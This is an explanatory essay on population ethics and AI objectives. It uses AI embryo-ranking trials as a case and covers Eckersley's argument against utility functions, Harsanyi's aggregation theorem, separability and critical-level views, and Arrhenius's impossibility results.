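# Can an AI system that affects who will exist be given a coherent utility objective?

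## AI decisions that affect who exists, and what a single objective would be

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its questions include whether ten billion people living well would be better than five billion living slightly better, and whether adding a happy person to the world improves it. Most of ethics and economics takes the people as given and considers only how to treat them. The modern debate about population ethics dates largely from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Population ethics matters for artificial intelligence because some AI systems already take part in decisions about who will exist, and because a common way to build a decision-making system is to give it a quantity to maximise. Such a system needs a ranking of outcomes. If the outcomes contain different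 people, the ranking implies a position on population ethics, even if the designers didn't intend one.

### Software that ranks embryos

The clearest current example is embryo selection in fertility treatment. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory fertilises several eggs, grows the embryos for five or six days, and picks one to transfer to the womb. Embryologists usually choose by grading the embryos' appearance under a microscope, but several companies now sell software that ranks the embryos from images. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of one such program, iDAScore, at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. iDAScore is a neural network developed using time-lapse images of 115,832 embryos, 14,644 of which had been transferred with a known result. It scores each new embryo on its chance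 of producing a pregnancy.

The researchers enrolled 1,066 women who each had at least two embryos to choose between. For every patient, an embryologist picked the best embryo by eye and recorded the choice before a computer randomly assigned the patient to a group. The clinic transferred the embryologist's pick in the control group and the embryo that the iDAScore software scored highest in the other group. Pregnancy with a fetal heartbeat followed for 257 of 533 patients in the control group (48.2%) and 248 of 533 in the software group (46.5%). The researchers wanted to show that the software was no more than 5 percentage points worse than embryologists. They could not, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better. One reason was that they had planned for a pregnancy rate of about 35% in the control group, and the higher rate made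 the trial too small for its purpose. The software took about 21 seconds per assessment, compared with 208 for embryologists. Its manufacturer, Vitrolife, paid for the trial, and company employees helped to design it and write it up, so bias in the product's favour is unlikely to explain the failure to meet the trial's aim.

The number of disagreements between iDAScore and the embryologist matters more for the question of who exists. In the software group, they chose different embryos for 179 of 523 patients, and just under 45% of those 179 became pregnant. About 80 pregnancies therefore began from an embryo that the embryologist would not have chosen for that transfer, and any children born from them are different people from those the embryologist's choices would have produced.

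Dirican (2026), in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, points out a limit to this influence. When a clinic freezes embryos and transfers them one at a time, ranking them changes the order of transfer but not the set of embryos, so it cannot raise the total number of births from that set. This holds for patients who continue until they have used every embryo. If a couple want one child and stop after the first success, the order determines which child they have.

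IVF clinics are adopting AI without waiting for better evidence. In *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, Chang (2026) reports that the share of IVF professionals using AI for any purpose rose from 24.8% in 2022 to 53.2% in 2025. Chang dates the first US clearance of a machine-learning tool for embryo assessment, CHLOE Blast, to September 2025. Alife Health (2026) announced clearance for its own product, Embryo Predict, in May 2026 and cited a randomised trial with 440 patients at seven US clinics, but gave no pregnancy rates. This is presumably the trial that Chang lists as LOTUS, with 442 patients, also at seven US clinics. LOTUS met its target of showing that the software was no worse than standard selection, but the result has appeared only as a conference report. Alife Health's *RSC Bay Area Is First in the Nation to Deploy FDA-Cleared AI* (2026)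 reports that a Californian clinic began using the product routinely in June. It also calls the product the first of its kind to win clearance, which Chang's dates contradict.

In a committee opinion, *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine recommends caution and more trials before widespread adoption. King's Global Affairs (2026), in *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway*, reports that Britain's fertility regulator has concluded that time-lapse imaging makes no difference to treatment results, with or without AI, and that some British clinics still charge for it. IVF involves many people, with more than 100,000 US births in 2024 according to Bonhomme (2026) in *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?*.

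The bioethicist Julian Koplin said in Monash University's *Ethical concerns over AI choosing which embryos may be born* that "computer algorithms are beginning to make decisions about who is brought into the world". This overstates the formal role of a tool like Embryo Predict, which is cleared only as an aid to the embryologist, but in practice such a tool may come close to making the decision. In *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*, Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024) cite psychological research on automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. They add that embryologists might have a duty to defer to a program that reliably outperformed them, which would in effect leave the decision to the program.

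### Eckersley's list and his claim

Embryo ranking is a narrow task, but Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that the problem reaches much further. Eckersley is concerned with systems whose ordinary work is to make decisions about the welfare or existence of people in the future. He sets aside the self-driving car that must choose whom to hit, because he thinks a car that can foresee such a choice will almost always have been able to avoid it.

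He names autonomous weapons, which may have to trade threats to soldiers and civilians on one side against threats to those on the other. He also names the risk-assessment algorithms that criminal courts use, which weigh danger to the public against imprisonment that shortens the defendant's life. He includes software that helps allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money, because it trades off the life span, quality of life and fertility of many patients. He also includes open-ended AI agents that take important actions without their designers' input. One can add systems that could create digital minds, meaning programs with experiences of their own. Nobody knows whether software can have welfare. If it can, deciding whether to run one copy of such a program or ten thousand is a choice of population size, and a system that manages computing resources might make that choice many times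 a day.

Of the cases listed, weapons and court algorithms mainly affect who goes on living and how well, while fertility care, open-ended agents and digital minds bear much more directly on who is created.

Eckersley claims that such systems "should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense" or, in the words of his paper's subtitle, that an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function. He proposes that high-stakes systems carry explicit uncertainty about which outcomes are better. He answers the objection that present systems work on too small a scale for this to matter by arguing that the same conflicts already arise in bureaucratic decisions. The UK's National Health Service, for example, values treatments by the quality-adjusted life-years they save, and Eckersley holds that the impossibility results of population ethics apply to that measure as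 they would to an AI system using it. This answer is only partly persuasive, because those results concern comparisons between whole populations, often of very different sizes, and he offers no worked example of a deployed system that faces such a comparison.

He has a stronger answer to people who would let the system learn its objective from human feedback instead of writing it down themselves. If the system learns a single complete ranking, the theorems apply to that ranking however it was learned. Human supervisors who judge outcomes pair by pair will also pass on their own conflicting judgements to the system.

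### The terms of the problem

In this debate, a population is all the people who ever live in a possible course of events, each with a lifetime level of welfare. If a couple may have one child or none and nothing else changes, there are two possible populations, which differ only in whether they include the child. A welfare level is a number for how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it, say 80 for a long and contented life and 5 for one in which the good barely outweighs the illness. These numbers assume that welfare can be measured and compared between people. This is a large assumption, made in most of the arguments to see what follows from it. The neutral level, set at zero, is the welfare of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, such as one in which pleasure and pain balance out. A life of unrelieved suffering might be −20.

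A population-level objective is a rule that ranks whole populations. The ranking is complete if, for any two populations, it puts one above the other or counts them as equally good. The rule "X is better than Y only if nobody is worse off in X" is incomplete because it doesn't rank pairs in which one person gains and another loses. A ranking is transitive if, whenever it places X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it also places X at least as high as Z. Suppose a planner thinks a town of 100 is better than a town of 200, and a town of 200 is better than a town of 300. If her ranking is transitive, she must also prefer 100 to 300. If she prefers 300 to 100 instead, she ranks another town above each of the three. Eckersley calls a ranking that is both complete and transitive a "total ordering", where "total" means complete and doesn't refer to adding up welfare.

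A utility function gives every outcome one number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The simplest candidate for populations is the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare. If population A has 1,000 people at welfare 100 and population Z has a million people at welfare 1.2, their totals are 100,000 and 1,200,000, so the total view ranks Z higher. When outcomes are uncertain, a system with a utility function in the strict sense multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and compares the sums. An even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5, so it ranks below a certain 6. Such numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of outcomes, but using them to compare gambles requires the further axioms of expected utility.

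By these definitions, iDAScore ranks the embryos in the dish completely and transitively. Its scores measure the chance of a pregnancy. Parents and clinicians still make any judgement about how the child's life might go or how many children to have. The software therefore affects who exists without having a population-level objective. The philosophical difficulty begins when a designer replaces the pregnancy score with a number for how good the outcome is.

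### Which people, how many, and for how long

Parfit classified choices by whether they affect who will exist and how many people will exist. A hospital that divides a surgeon's hours between two patients affects neither, at least in the short run. A clinic that picks which of two embryos to transfer affects who will exist but not how many people will. A government that decides whether to pay for another thousand IVF cycles affects how many people there will be.

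The embryo case shows the problem that arises when different choices would create different people. Suppose a patient has two embryos, one of which would become a person with welfare 60 and the other a person with welfare 80, though no clinic could know this. The software ranks the first higher because it has the better chance of pregnancy, and the child born from it has a good life, with welfare 60. Most people would say that the other choice had the better outcome. But it would not have been better for this child, who would never have existed, and the person with welfare 80 lost nothing, because they never existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Koplin and colleagues raise it for programs that predict chromosomal abnormalities. If the program misses one and a child is born with the condition, it is hard to explain how the error wronged the child, provided that the child's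 life is worth living. They leave the problem open but note that the parents may have their own complaint.

The designers of an objective must decide whether an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody. If the objective simply compares 60 with 80, they have accepted that it can. If they instead hold the person-affecting view, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, they so far have no reason to prefer the embryo that would lead to the better life.

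When every outcome has the same number of people, ranking outcomes by total welfare and by average welfare gives the same order. When the number varies, the two rankings can differ. For example, adding a person with a welfare of 40 to a population of two people at 80 each raises the total from 160 to 200 but lowers the average from 80 to about 67.

Deciding who comes to exist also differs from deciding who goes on existing. Koplin and colleagues mention United Nations principles that forbid handing life-and-death decisions to machines, and ask whether choosing an embryo is such a decision. They write that in a sense it is, but that it concerns "the creation of life, not the possible deaths of existing persons". A weapon that kills a thirty-year-old woman takes away the future of someone who already had plans and attachments. Most philosophers would not describe leaving an embryo in the freezer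 that way, though some people would. A population, as defined above, does not record this difference. The woman's early death appears as a lower lifetime total, perhaps 30 instead of 80, and a new person appears as an extra entry. Under a rule that only adds up the entries, a birth that adds 50 cancels out the 50 lost through her death. Anyone who thinks the death matters more has to build that into the objective separately.

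### Freedom from contradiction and agreement with moral judgement

Whether an AI system can have a coherent objective for choices that affect who exists is a separate question from whether that objective would be morally acceptable, and the two are often confused. A ranking is coherent if it contains no cycles and, in the strict sense, also satisfies the axioms of expected utility. Coherence is easy to achieve. For example, ranking outcomes only by how many people exist is coherent, even though it places a million people in agony above a thousand who are content.

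A ranking is satisfactory if it is coherent and meets a stated list of adequacy conditions, which are firm moral judgements written as requirements on the ranking. One mild condition is that, of two populations the same size, one is better if everyone in it has the same welfare and that level is higher than anyone's in the other. Ranking populations by size alone fails this condition. The total view meets it but ranks Z above A, an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion, so whether the total view is satisfactory depends on whether the list includes a condition against that result. Likewise, any claim that a satisfactory objective is impossible is relative to a particular list.

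Eckersley argues that formal definitions of a good outcome for a population appear to violate strong human intuitions, not that they contradict themselves, although his subtitle sounds like a claim about coherence. He allows that a designer could accept one of the unwelcome results and keep the utility function, but he calls doing so now "irresponsible" because the ethics is so uncertain and there is so little political agreement about which result to accept. That judgement is separate from his mathematics, and a reader could accept either without the other.

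Both questions matter more for a machine that maximises a number than for a person who holds a moral theory. A philosopher can defend the total view in print and still refuse to help bring about Z, and a legislature can pass a law whose absurd implications never arise in practice. But a system that always takes the available action with the highest score will act on every implication of its ranking that is within its power, including those its designers never considered. If the ranking contains a cycle, there may be no highest-ranked option, and the system's choice will then depend on arbitrary details such as the order in which it compares its options.

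Eckersley gives an example of how the effect of a sensible-looking objective can change as the population grows. Suppose designers want both total and average welfare to count, and define the score as the total plus eight billion times the average. At a population of eight billion, roughly today's, the two parts are equal. If technology later allowed 800 billion people to live, the average would contribute only about 1% of the score. With the same objective, the system would then behave almost as if it had been told to maximise the total alone.

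## The argument that a consistent system must add up welfare

Eckersley's mixed score, total welfare plus eight billion times the average, is consistent, and so are countless other ways of scoring populations. A line of argument that began in economics in the 1940s and 1950s narrows the choice sharply. It concludes that if the ranking of gambles meets certain conditions, and whatever is better for everyone is better overall, then overall value is a sum of people's welfare. Later work extended the argument to populations of different sizes. In that version, each life adds its welfare minus a constant, and the total view sets the constant to zero. The argument needs premises beyond consistency, and most of the controversy is about those premises.

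### The axioms of expected utility

A system that affects who exists can rarely be certain what its actions will lead to, so it has to rank gambles as well as outcomes. Decision theorists call a gamble with known probabilities a lottery. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a set of conditions, or axioms, on a ranking of lotteries. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has four. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes. The other two concern mixtures of lotteries:

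- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, this order stays the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery, Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

A ranking of all the lotteries over a finite list of outcomes satisfies these axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number so that lotteries rank in order of their expected numbers. Because of continuity, any outcome ranked between the best and the worst is exactly as good as some lottery over those two, and the chances in that lottery determine its number. If the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1, an outcome exactly as good as a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst gets 0.75. The end points are arbitrary, and if they were 1 and 5 instead, the same outcome would get 4. The system doesn't have to calculate these numbers for its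 choices to fit the ranking.

Each axiom has its critics. Completeness requires a ranking between any two options, such as, in the encyclopedia's example, two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think rationality doesn't require this, though some argue that gaps in a ranking leave a system open to exploitation. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose a system holds option A and ranks B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but ranks A above C. It would swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back, leaving it with the same option and less money.

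Independence conflicts with how many people actually choose, as the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953. In one example, a single ticket is drawn at random from 100. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. But when the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, many of the same people prefer the $2,500. The two choices differ only in that 66 of the tickets pay $2,400 under either option in the first and nothing under either option in the second. By independence, that difference shouldn't affect which option a person prefers. The example is a reason to doubt that the axiom is obvious, though it doesn't show that a machine should choose as people do.

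Nothing in the axioms concerns welfare, so even a ranking by expected population size alone satisfies all four.

### Harsanyi's theorem with two people and a coin

The economist John Harsanyi connected the overall ranking to the good of individuals in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves sets out Harsanyi's aggregation theorem for a fixed group of people in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The theorem assumes that the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms, and that the overall ranking does too. It also assumes the ex ante Pareto principle: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means that the principle judges people's prospects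 before anyone knows the outcome. If these premises hold, the overall ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, which are the numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction gives for each person.

To illustrate the argument, suppose Ann and Bob exist whatever happens and can have any combination of welfare levels. Welfare is measured so that, for each of them, an even chance of 60 or 0 is exactly as good as a guaranteed 30. Let W(60, 40) be the overall value of the outcome in which Ann has 60 and Bob has 40, and let W(0, 0) = 0. There are two policies, and the outcome of each depends on a coin toss.

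| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann 60, Bob 40 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Apart | Ann 60, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 40 |

Under both policies, Ann has an even chance of 60 or 0, and Bob has an even chance of 40 or 0. Neither policy is better for either of them, so by the Pareto principle the policies are equally good overall. Because the overall ranking also obeys the axioms, the value of each policy is the average of its values for heads and tails. So half of W(60, 40) plus half of W(0, 0) must equal half of W(60, 0) plus half of W(0, 40). Since W(0, 0) is zero, doubling both sides gives W(60, 40) = W(60, 0) + W(0, 40). The overall value is the sum of one part that depends only on Ann and another that depends only on Bob.

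Each part is also proportional to welfare. If Bob's welfare is 0 throughout, a guaranteed 30 is as good for Ann as an even chance of 60 or 0, so W(30, 0) is half of W(60, 0). The same reasoning works for other probabilities. The overall value is therefore a weight times Ann's welfare plus a weight times Bob's, and the Pareto principle makes both weights positive. If the ranking is impartial, so that swapping Ann and Bob makes no difference, the weights are equal. With both weights at 1, the outcome with 60 and 40 is worth 100. An online essay, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to a hypothetical benevolent AI, whose objective is then a weighted sum of people's utilities.

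Equal weights are meaningful only if one unit of welfare is the same amount for Ann as for Bob. The construction doesn't guarantee this, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. Greaves also discusses an objection by Amartya Sen and John Weymark that numbers derived from gambles may not measure welfare at all. Suppose some independent measure of welfare existed, and the numbers derived from gambles were its square roots. Raising one person from 0 to 25 on the independent measure would then add 5 to Harsanyi's sum, while raising another from 75 to 100 would add only about 1.3. Greaves replies that "welfare" was never precise enough to pick out a single scale before decision theory provided one, so Harsanyi did not confuse two different quantities by adopting it. This seems a good defence of Harsanyi, but the designer of a system must still choose a scale, because two systems that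 add up welfare on different scales will sometimes act differently.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. When people hold different beliefs, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain, the Pareto principle for prospects can conflict with expected-utility reasoning about outcomes. Suppose a project would raise Ann's welfare by 10 and lower Bob's by 12 in a wet year, and would lower Ann's by 12 and raise Bob's by 10 in a dry one. If Ann is 95% sure of a wet year and Bob is 95% sure of a dry one, each expects to gain 8.9, although the project lowers their combined welfare by 2 whatever the weather. A system could avoid this conflict by using its own probabilities for everybody, but it would then sometimes reject a project that everyone affected wanted.

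### When the number of people can change

Harsanyi's argument gives a separate sum of welfare for each fixed group, such as Ann and Bob, but doesn't settle how to compare groups of different sizes. The theorem is consistent with valuing a population of *n* people at its total welfare multiplied by one number that depends on *n*, plus another number that depends on *n*. The average view multiplies the total by 1/*n* and adds nothing, so it meets all of Harsanyi's conditions, yet it often differs from the total view on whether to create someone.

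The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed the premise that closes this gap. Under this premise, which philosophers usually call separability, the ranking of two options should not depend on people whom the choice leaves unaffected, including whether those people exist at all. Suppose that in at least one case, adding a person at some welfare level *c* leaves things exactly as good as before. The people already there are unaffected, so by separability their number and welfare make no difference to the comparison. Adding someone at *c*, known as the critical level, must then be neutral in every population.

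Now compare two people at 80 and 60 with three people at 50, and suppose that *c* is 20. Adding a person at 20 to the pair leaves its value unchanged and makes the two populations the same size, so their sums can be compared. The pair is better, with 160 against 150. Subtracting 20 from each person's welfare before adding gives the same ranking, because the pair's total is 60 plus 40, or 100, and the trio's is three times 30, or 90. If *c* were 0, the totals would be 140 and 150, and the trio would be better. Any smaller population can be brought up to the size of a larger one by adding people at *c*. The value of a population is therefore the total after subtracting *c* from each person's welfare.

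*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* gives a more general result that doesn't use Harsanyi's argument about lotteries. Separability between all people, impartiality, completeness, the Pareto principle for outcomes and a form of continuity together lead to a family of additive views. These include the total view, the critical-level view and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for worse-off people before adding. The article credits the result to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson and to Thomas's chapter *Separability in Population Ethics* (2022).

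The axioms do not determine the value of *c*. Adding 10 to everyone's welfare score changes no ranking in a fixed population, but it favours the larger of two populations of different sizes, so a designer has to decide which lives are neutral additions. Thornley (2024), in *Critical-set views, biographical identity, and the long term*, argues for dropping the constant, because a view that subtracts something for every life depends on what counts as one life. With a constant of 10, a single life at 100 contributes 90, but the same welfare divided between two lives of 50 contributes 80. The total view, which subtracts nothing, gives 100 in both cases.

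### Risk about how many people there will be

Separability alone is not enough when population size is uncertain. *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population* (Spears and Zuber, 2021) discusses a 1998 theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson under which a system could add up each person's welfare minus the critical level, apply any increasing function to the total, and only then take the expectation. The system would rank outcomes that involve no risk exactly as an additive view does, but it could be far more cautious about risk.

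Ten billion people for certain and an even chance of five or fifteen billion have the same expected sum if everyone has the same welfare above *c*. If the function flattens out as the sum grows, the certain ten billion ranks higher. Spears and Zuber rule this out by requiring society to be neutral about risks to population size when everyone would be equally well off. Together with separability and some basic axioms, this condition leads to the expected value of an additive sum, though possibly a prioritarian one. They point out that this neutrality is widely acceptable, since the average view satisfies it too. Someone who thinks the risk of a much smaller future deserves extra weight has a reason to reject it.

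Harsanyi's Pareto principle also rules out the flattening function, because the principle determines how the ranking treats risk to people who exist in every outcome. With that function, the cautious system would have to refuse some gambles that are better for each of these people.

### Fairness and equality

In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's use of independence. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is just as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. Greaves lists him among those who doubt that the overall ranking should obey the expected-utility axioms, whether or not they are good rules for an individual.

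One reply to Diamond's objection is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is different from never having had a chance, and if the descriptions include that difference, independence no longer implies that the two procedures are equally good. The objective can still be a sum of welfare if being denied a chance lowers Bob's welfare, but it needs another term if the unfairness makes the outcome worse without making it worse for Bob. The objection also seems weaker for choices about who will exist, because when a clinic transfers one of two embryos without drawing lots, it is hard to say who was denied a fair chance.

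A different objection, about equality, applies to the step with Ann, Bob and the coin. If the amounts are 50 each instead of 60 and 40, Together leaves both of them with 50 or both with 0, while Apart always leaves one with 50 and the other with 0. *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) traces this kind of case to Roger Myerson. Each person's prospects are the same under both policies, but an egalitarian can prefer Together because it never leaves one of them worse off than the other. Prioritarianism doesn't support that preference, since it also adds up contributions person by person and so ranks the policies equally. An egalitarian who prefers Together has to give up the ex ante Pareto principle, and with it Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare.

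Egalitarian rankings also give odd results when existence is uncertain. Spears and Zuber examine one that scores each outcome by the welfare level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. In their example, one possible person would have welfare 2 and another would have 1. The egalitarian rule can favour moving a 25% chance of existing from the person who would have 2 to the person who would have 1, because the better-off person might otherwise live alongside a third person at 1. An additive view gives the chance to the person who would have 2.

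### People who might never exist

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist under every option. Extending the Pareto principle to possible people requires a value for prospects such as a 50% chance of a life at welfare level 80 and a 50% chance of never existing. If non-existence is worth *c* to a person, adding up everyone's prospects amounts to summing welfare minus *c* for each person who exists. If *c* is 0, the result is the total view.

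Many philosophers deny that non-existence can have any value for anyone, because there is nobody for it to be good or bad for. On their view, we cannot use the Pareto principle to compare a life with no life at all. This position is hard to maintain once there is risk. A 99.9% chance of a life at welfare level 80 and a 0.1% chance of non-existence looks like a better prospect for someone than a certain life at level 5, but it isn't clear why it would be better if non-existence has no place on the welfare scale.

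Gustafsson and colleagues avoid the problem by applying their condition only to people who are certain to exist. They also derive the expected sum instead of assuming expected utility at the start. The derivation uses their other axioms and the assumption that a policy is better if its outcome would be better however the uncertainty turned out. Two of their assumptions still involve comparing existence with non-existence. One is that any two populations are comparable, whatever their sizes. The other is that, for some welfare level, adding a person at that level to a group who are all at that level is neutral. These are claims about which outcome is better overall, so they don't require existence to be better for the person created. Anyone who holds the person-affecting view can still reject them.

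### Whether the long dead should affect a choice

The best-known argument for separability is about ancient Egypt. Suppose a couple could have a child with welfare 40. Under the average view, the birth makes things better if everyone else who ever lives has an average welfare of 30, and worse if that average is 50. The couple would therefore need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* traces the objection to Jefferson McMahan in 1981 and the Egyptian example to Parfit in 1984. Under an additive view, the couple would need to know only the child's welfare and any effects on other people. An AI system with an additive objective could likewise ignore everyone it could not affect, which would be very convenient but is not a moral reason to accept the view.

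Gustafsson and colleagues give a moral argument that doesn't depend on the Egyptians. Suppose two policies, U and V, affect only people who are certain to exist, and a ranking puts U higher if some bystander also exists but V higher if the bystander doesn't. Now let a fair coin decide whether the bystander exists, with heads meaning they do. One plan follows U on heads and V on tails, and the other does the reverse. By that ranking, the first plan must be better, because it gives the better result however the coin lands. But under both plans, everyone certain to exist has an even chance of getting what U or V would give them, and the bystander is unaffected, so the plans should be equally good. To avoid this contradiction, the ranking of U and V can't depend on whether the bystander exists.

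They also give an example in which the average view goes against the interests of the only person affected. Cara exists only if a coin lands heads, and then has welfare 1. Dan certainly exists. The first policy gives him 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and the second gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second policy is better for Dan, who has an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of 7 or 1, and it makes no difference to Cara. But the expected average is 4 under the first policy and only 3 under the second, because Dan gets his 9 on heads, when it is averaged with Cara's 1.

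These arguments are less decisive against someone who thinks relations between people matter in themselves. An egalitarian may say that the presence of an extra person at 50 does matter to a choice if it determines whether the others' lives create inequality. Others may hold that another life adds less when many very similar lives already exist. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* allows that the objection about the dead does not apply equally to every departure from separability. The objection is strongest against rankings in which facts about distant, unconnected people can reverse a choice.

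Rejecting separability may also make less practical difference than it seems. Tarsney and Thomas show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many non-additive views come to agree with additive ones when the population unaffected by the choice is large enough. Suppose 100 billion unaffected people have an average welfare of 30. Adding 1,000 people at 40 raises the overall average by almost exactly 10,000 divided by 100 billion, and adding 2,500 people at 35 raises it by almost exactly 12,500 divided by the same number. The average view therefore ranks the second option higher, as a critical-level view with a constant of 30 would. The unaffected people still matter to the ranking, but mainly because their average welfare sets the constant.

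### Coherent objectives exist

A coherent population-level objective exists however these disputes turn out. One such objective assigns each possible population its total welfare and ranks lotteries by their expected total. If the possible populations are limited in size and welfare, every expected total is finite, so the ranking is complete and has no cycles. Mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third cannot reverse their order. A lottery whose expected total lies between those of two others ranks equally with some mixture of them. The total view therefore satisfies all four axioms, as does a critical-level view with any constant critical level.

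The expected average passes the same test for populations with at least one member, as does Eckersley's mixed score. So a consistent system does not have to add up welfare. Accepting both separability and the ex ante Pareto principle commits designers to adding it up, minus a constant, but both are moral premises. Designers who reject separability can give a system the average view without contradiction, provided they accept that the welfare of people long dead may decide whether the system favours another birth.

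## The impossibility theorems of population ethics

The total view, the critical-level view, the average view and Eckersley's mixed score are all coherent, but each conflicts with some firm and widely held judgement about which populations are better. Since the 1980s, philosophers and economists have proved that, for several short lists of such judgements, no ranking of populations can satisfy every judgement on the list, and the simplest proof uses only three populations.

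### Three populations that form a cycle

| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 people at 101 and 999,000 at 1 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |
| Z | 1,000,000 people at 1.2 | 1,200,000 | 1.2 |

Population A is a thousand people with superb lives. In A+, each of them is slightly better off, and another 999,000 people exist whose lives are just worth living. Since the original thousand gain and the added lives contain more good than bad, it is hard to see how A+ could be worse than A. Z has as many people as A+, with a higher total, a higher mean and no inequality. In the move from A+ to Z, the best-off thousand together lose 99,800 units of welfare and everyone else together gains 199,800, so Z seems better than A+. Yet every life in Z is barely worth living, and most people judge that A is at least as good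 as Z.

No transitive ranking can agree with all of these judgements. If A is at least as good as Z, and Z is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is no worse than A.

The example is a version of the mere addition paradox from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit's version adds people whose lives are worth living without affecting anyone else, which is what "mere addition" means. Parfit had doubts about this step. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, quotes his comment that most people easily believe A+ is worse than A if the extra lives are only just worth living. This is harder to believe here because the original people also gain, though someone who thinks the new inequality is very bad might still believe it.

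Anyone who keeps the judgements about A+ has to accept that Z is better than A. Parfit called the general form of this result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people who all have the same very high welfare, some population of people with very low positive welfare is better, other things being equal. The second population may have to be enormous. Arrhenius borrows Parfit's picture of what such lives might be like, in which people work on an assembly line, eat potatoes and listen to Muzak.

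The paradox doesn't depend on these particular numbers, or on totals and averages. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a short general proof from three conditions. Suppose there are 1,000 people at 100. Under Dominance Addition, raising them all to 101 and adding any number of people at 1 leaves things at least as good. Under Inequality Aversion, if enough people are at 1, it is at least as good for everyone to be at 2 instead. On the total view, this takes at least 99,000 people at 1, since each of the original thousand loses 99 and each newcomer gains 1. Another ranking might require far more, but the condition is met as long as some number is enough. Under Egalitarian Dominance, it is better still if everyone is at 3. A large population at 3 is therefore better than the original thousand at 100. Eckersley takes these conditions from a book manuscript by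 Arrhenius and considers the result more compelling than Parfit's paradox.

### Arrhenius's theorem of 2000

Many writers escaped the paradox by rejecting mere addition. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested this to readers who could not accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson made the same choice. Arrhenius therefore left mere addition off his list and proved that a conflict remains. His theorem of 2000 covers complete and transitive rankings based only on people's welfare, and it has three conditions:

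- Dominance: of two populations of the same size, one is better if every person in it has higher welfare than anyone in the other.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the original population, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- Minimal Non-Extreme Priority: for some number *n*, adding *n* people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

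Any ranking that meets these conditions implies at least one of the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The Sadistic Conclusion is that, when existing people are unaffected, "it can be better to add people with negative welfare rather than positive welfare". The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal population of the same size with lower average welfare.

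The priority condition is included to rule out rankings like maximin, which compares populations only by their worst-off member. Maximin meets the other two conditions and avoids all three conclusions. But it ranks a population with a million people at welfare 100 and one at −1 below a population of a million and one people at welfare 1, and it would do so no matter how many people were at 100.

Eckersley restates the theorem informally as a list of six conclusions, at least one of which every complete ranking must imply. He states at least two of them more strongly than Arrhenius does. In his version of the Sadistic Conclusion, for any large enough addition of people with positive welfare, adding some small group of horribly tortured people would be better. Arrhenius's version requires only that adding people with negative welfare can be preferred to adding people with positive welfare.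 Eckersley also lists what Arrhenius calls the Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, that for every equal population of two or more, some worse-off, unequal alternative is better. The theorem establishes only that this might happen in some case.

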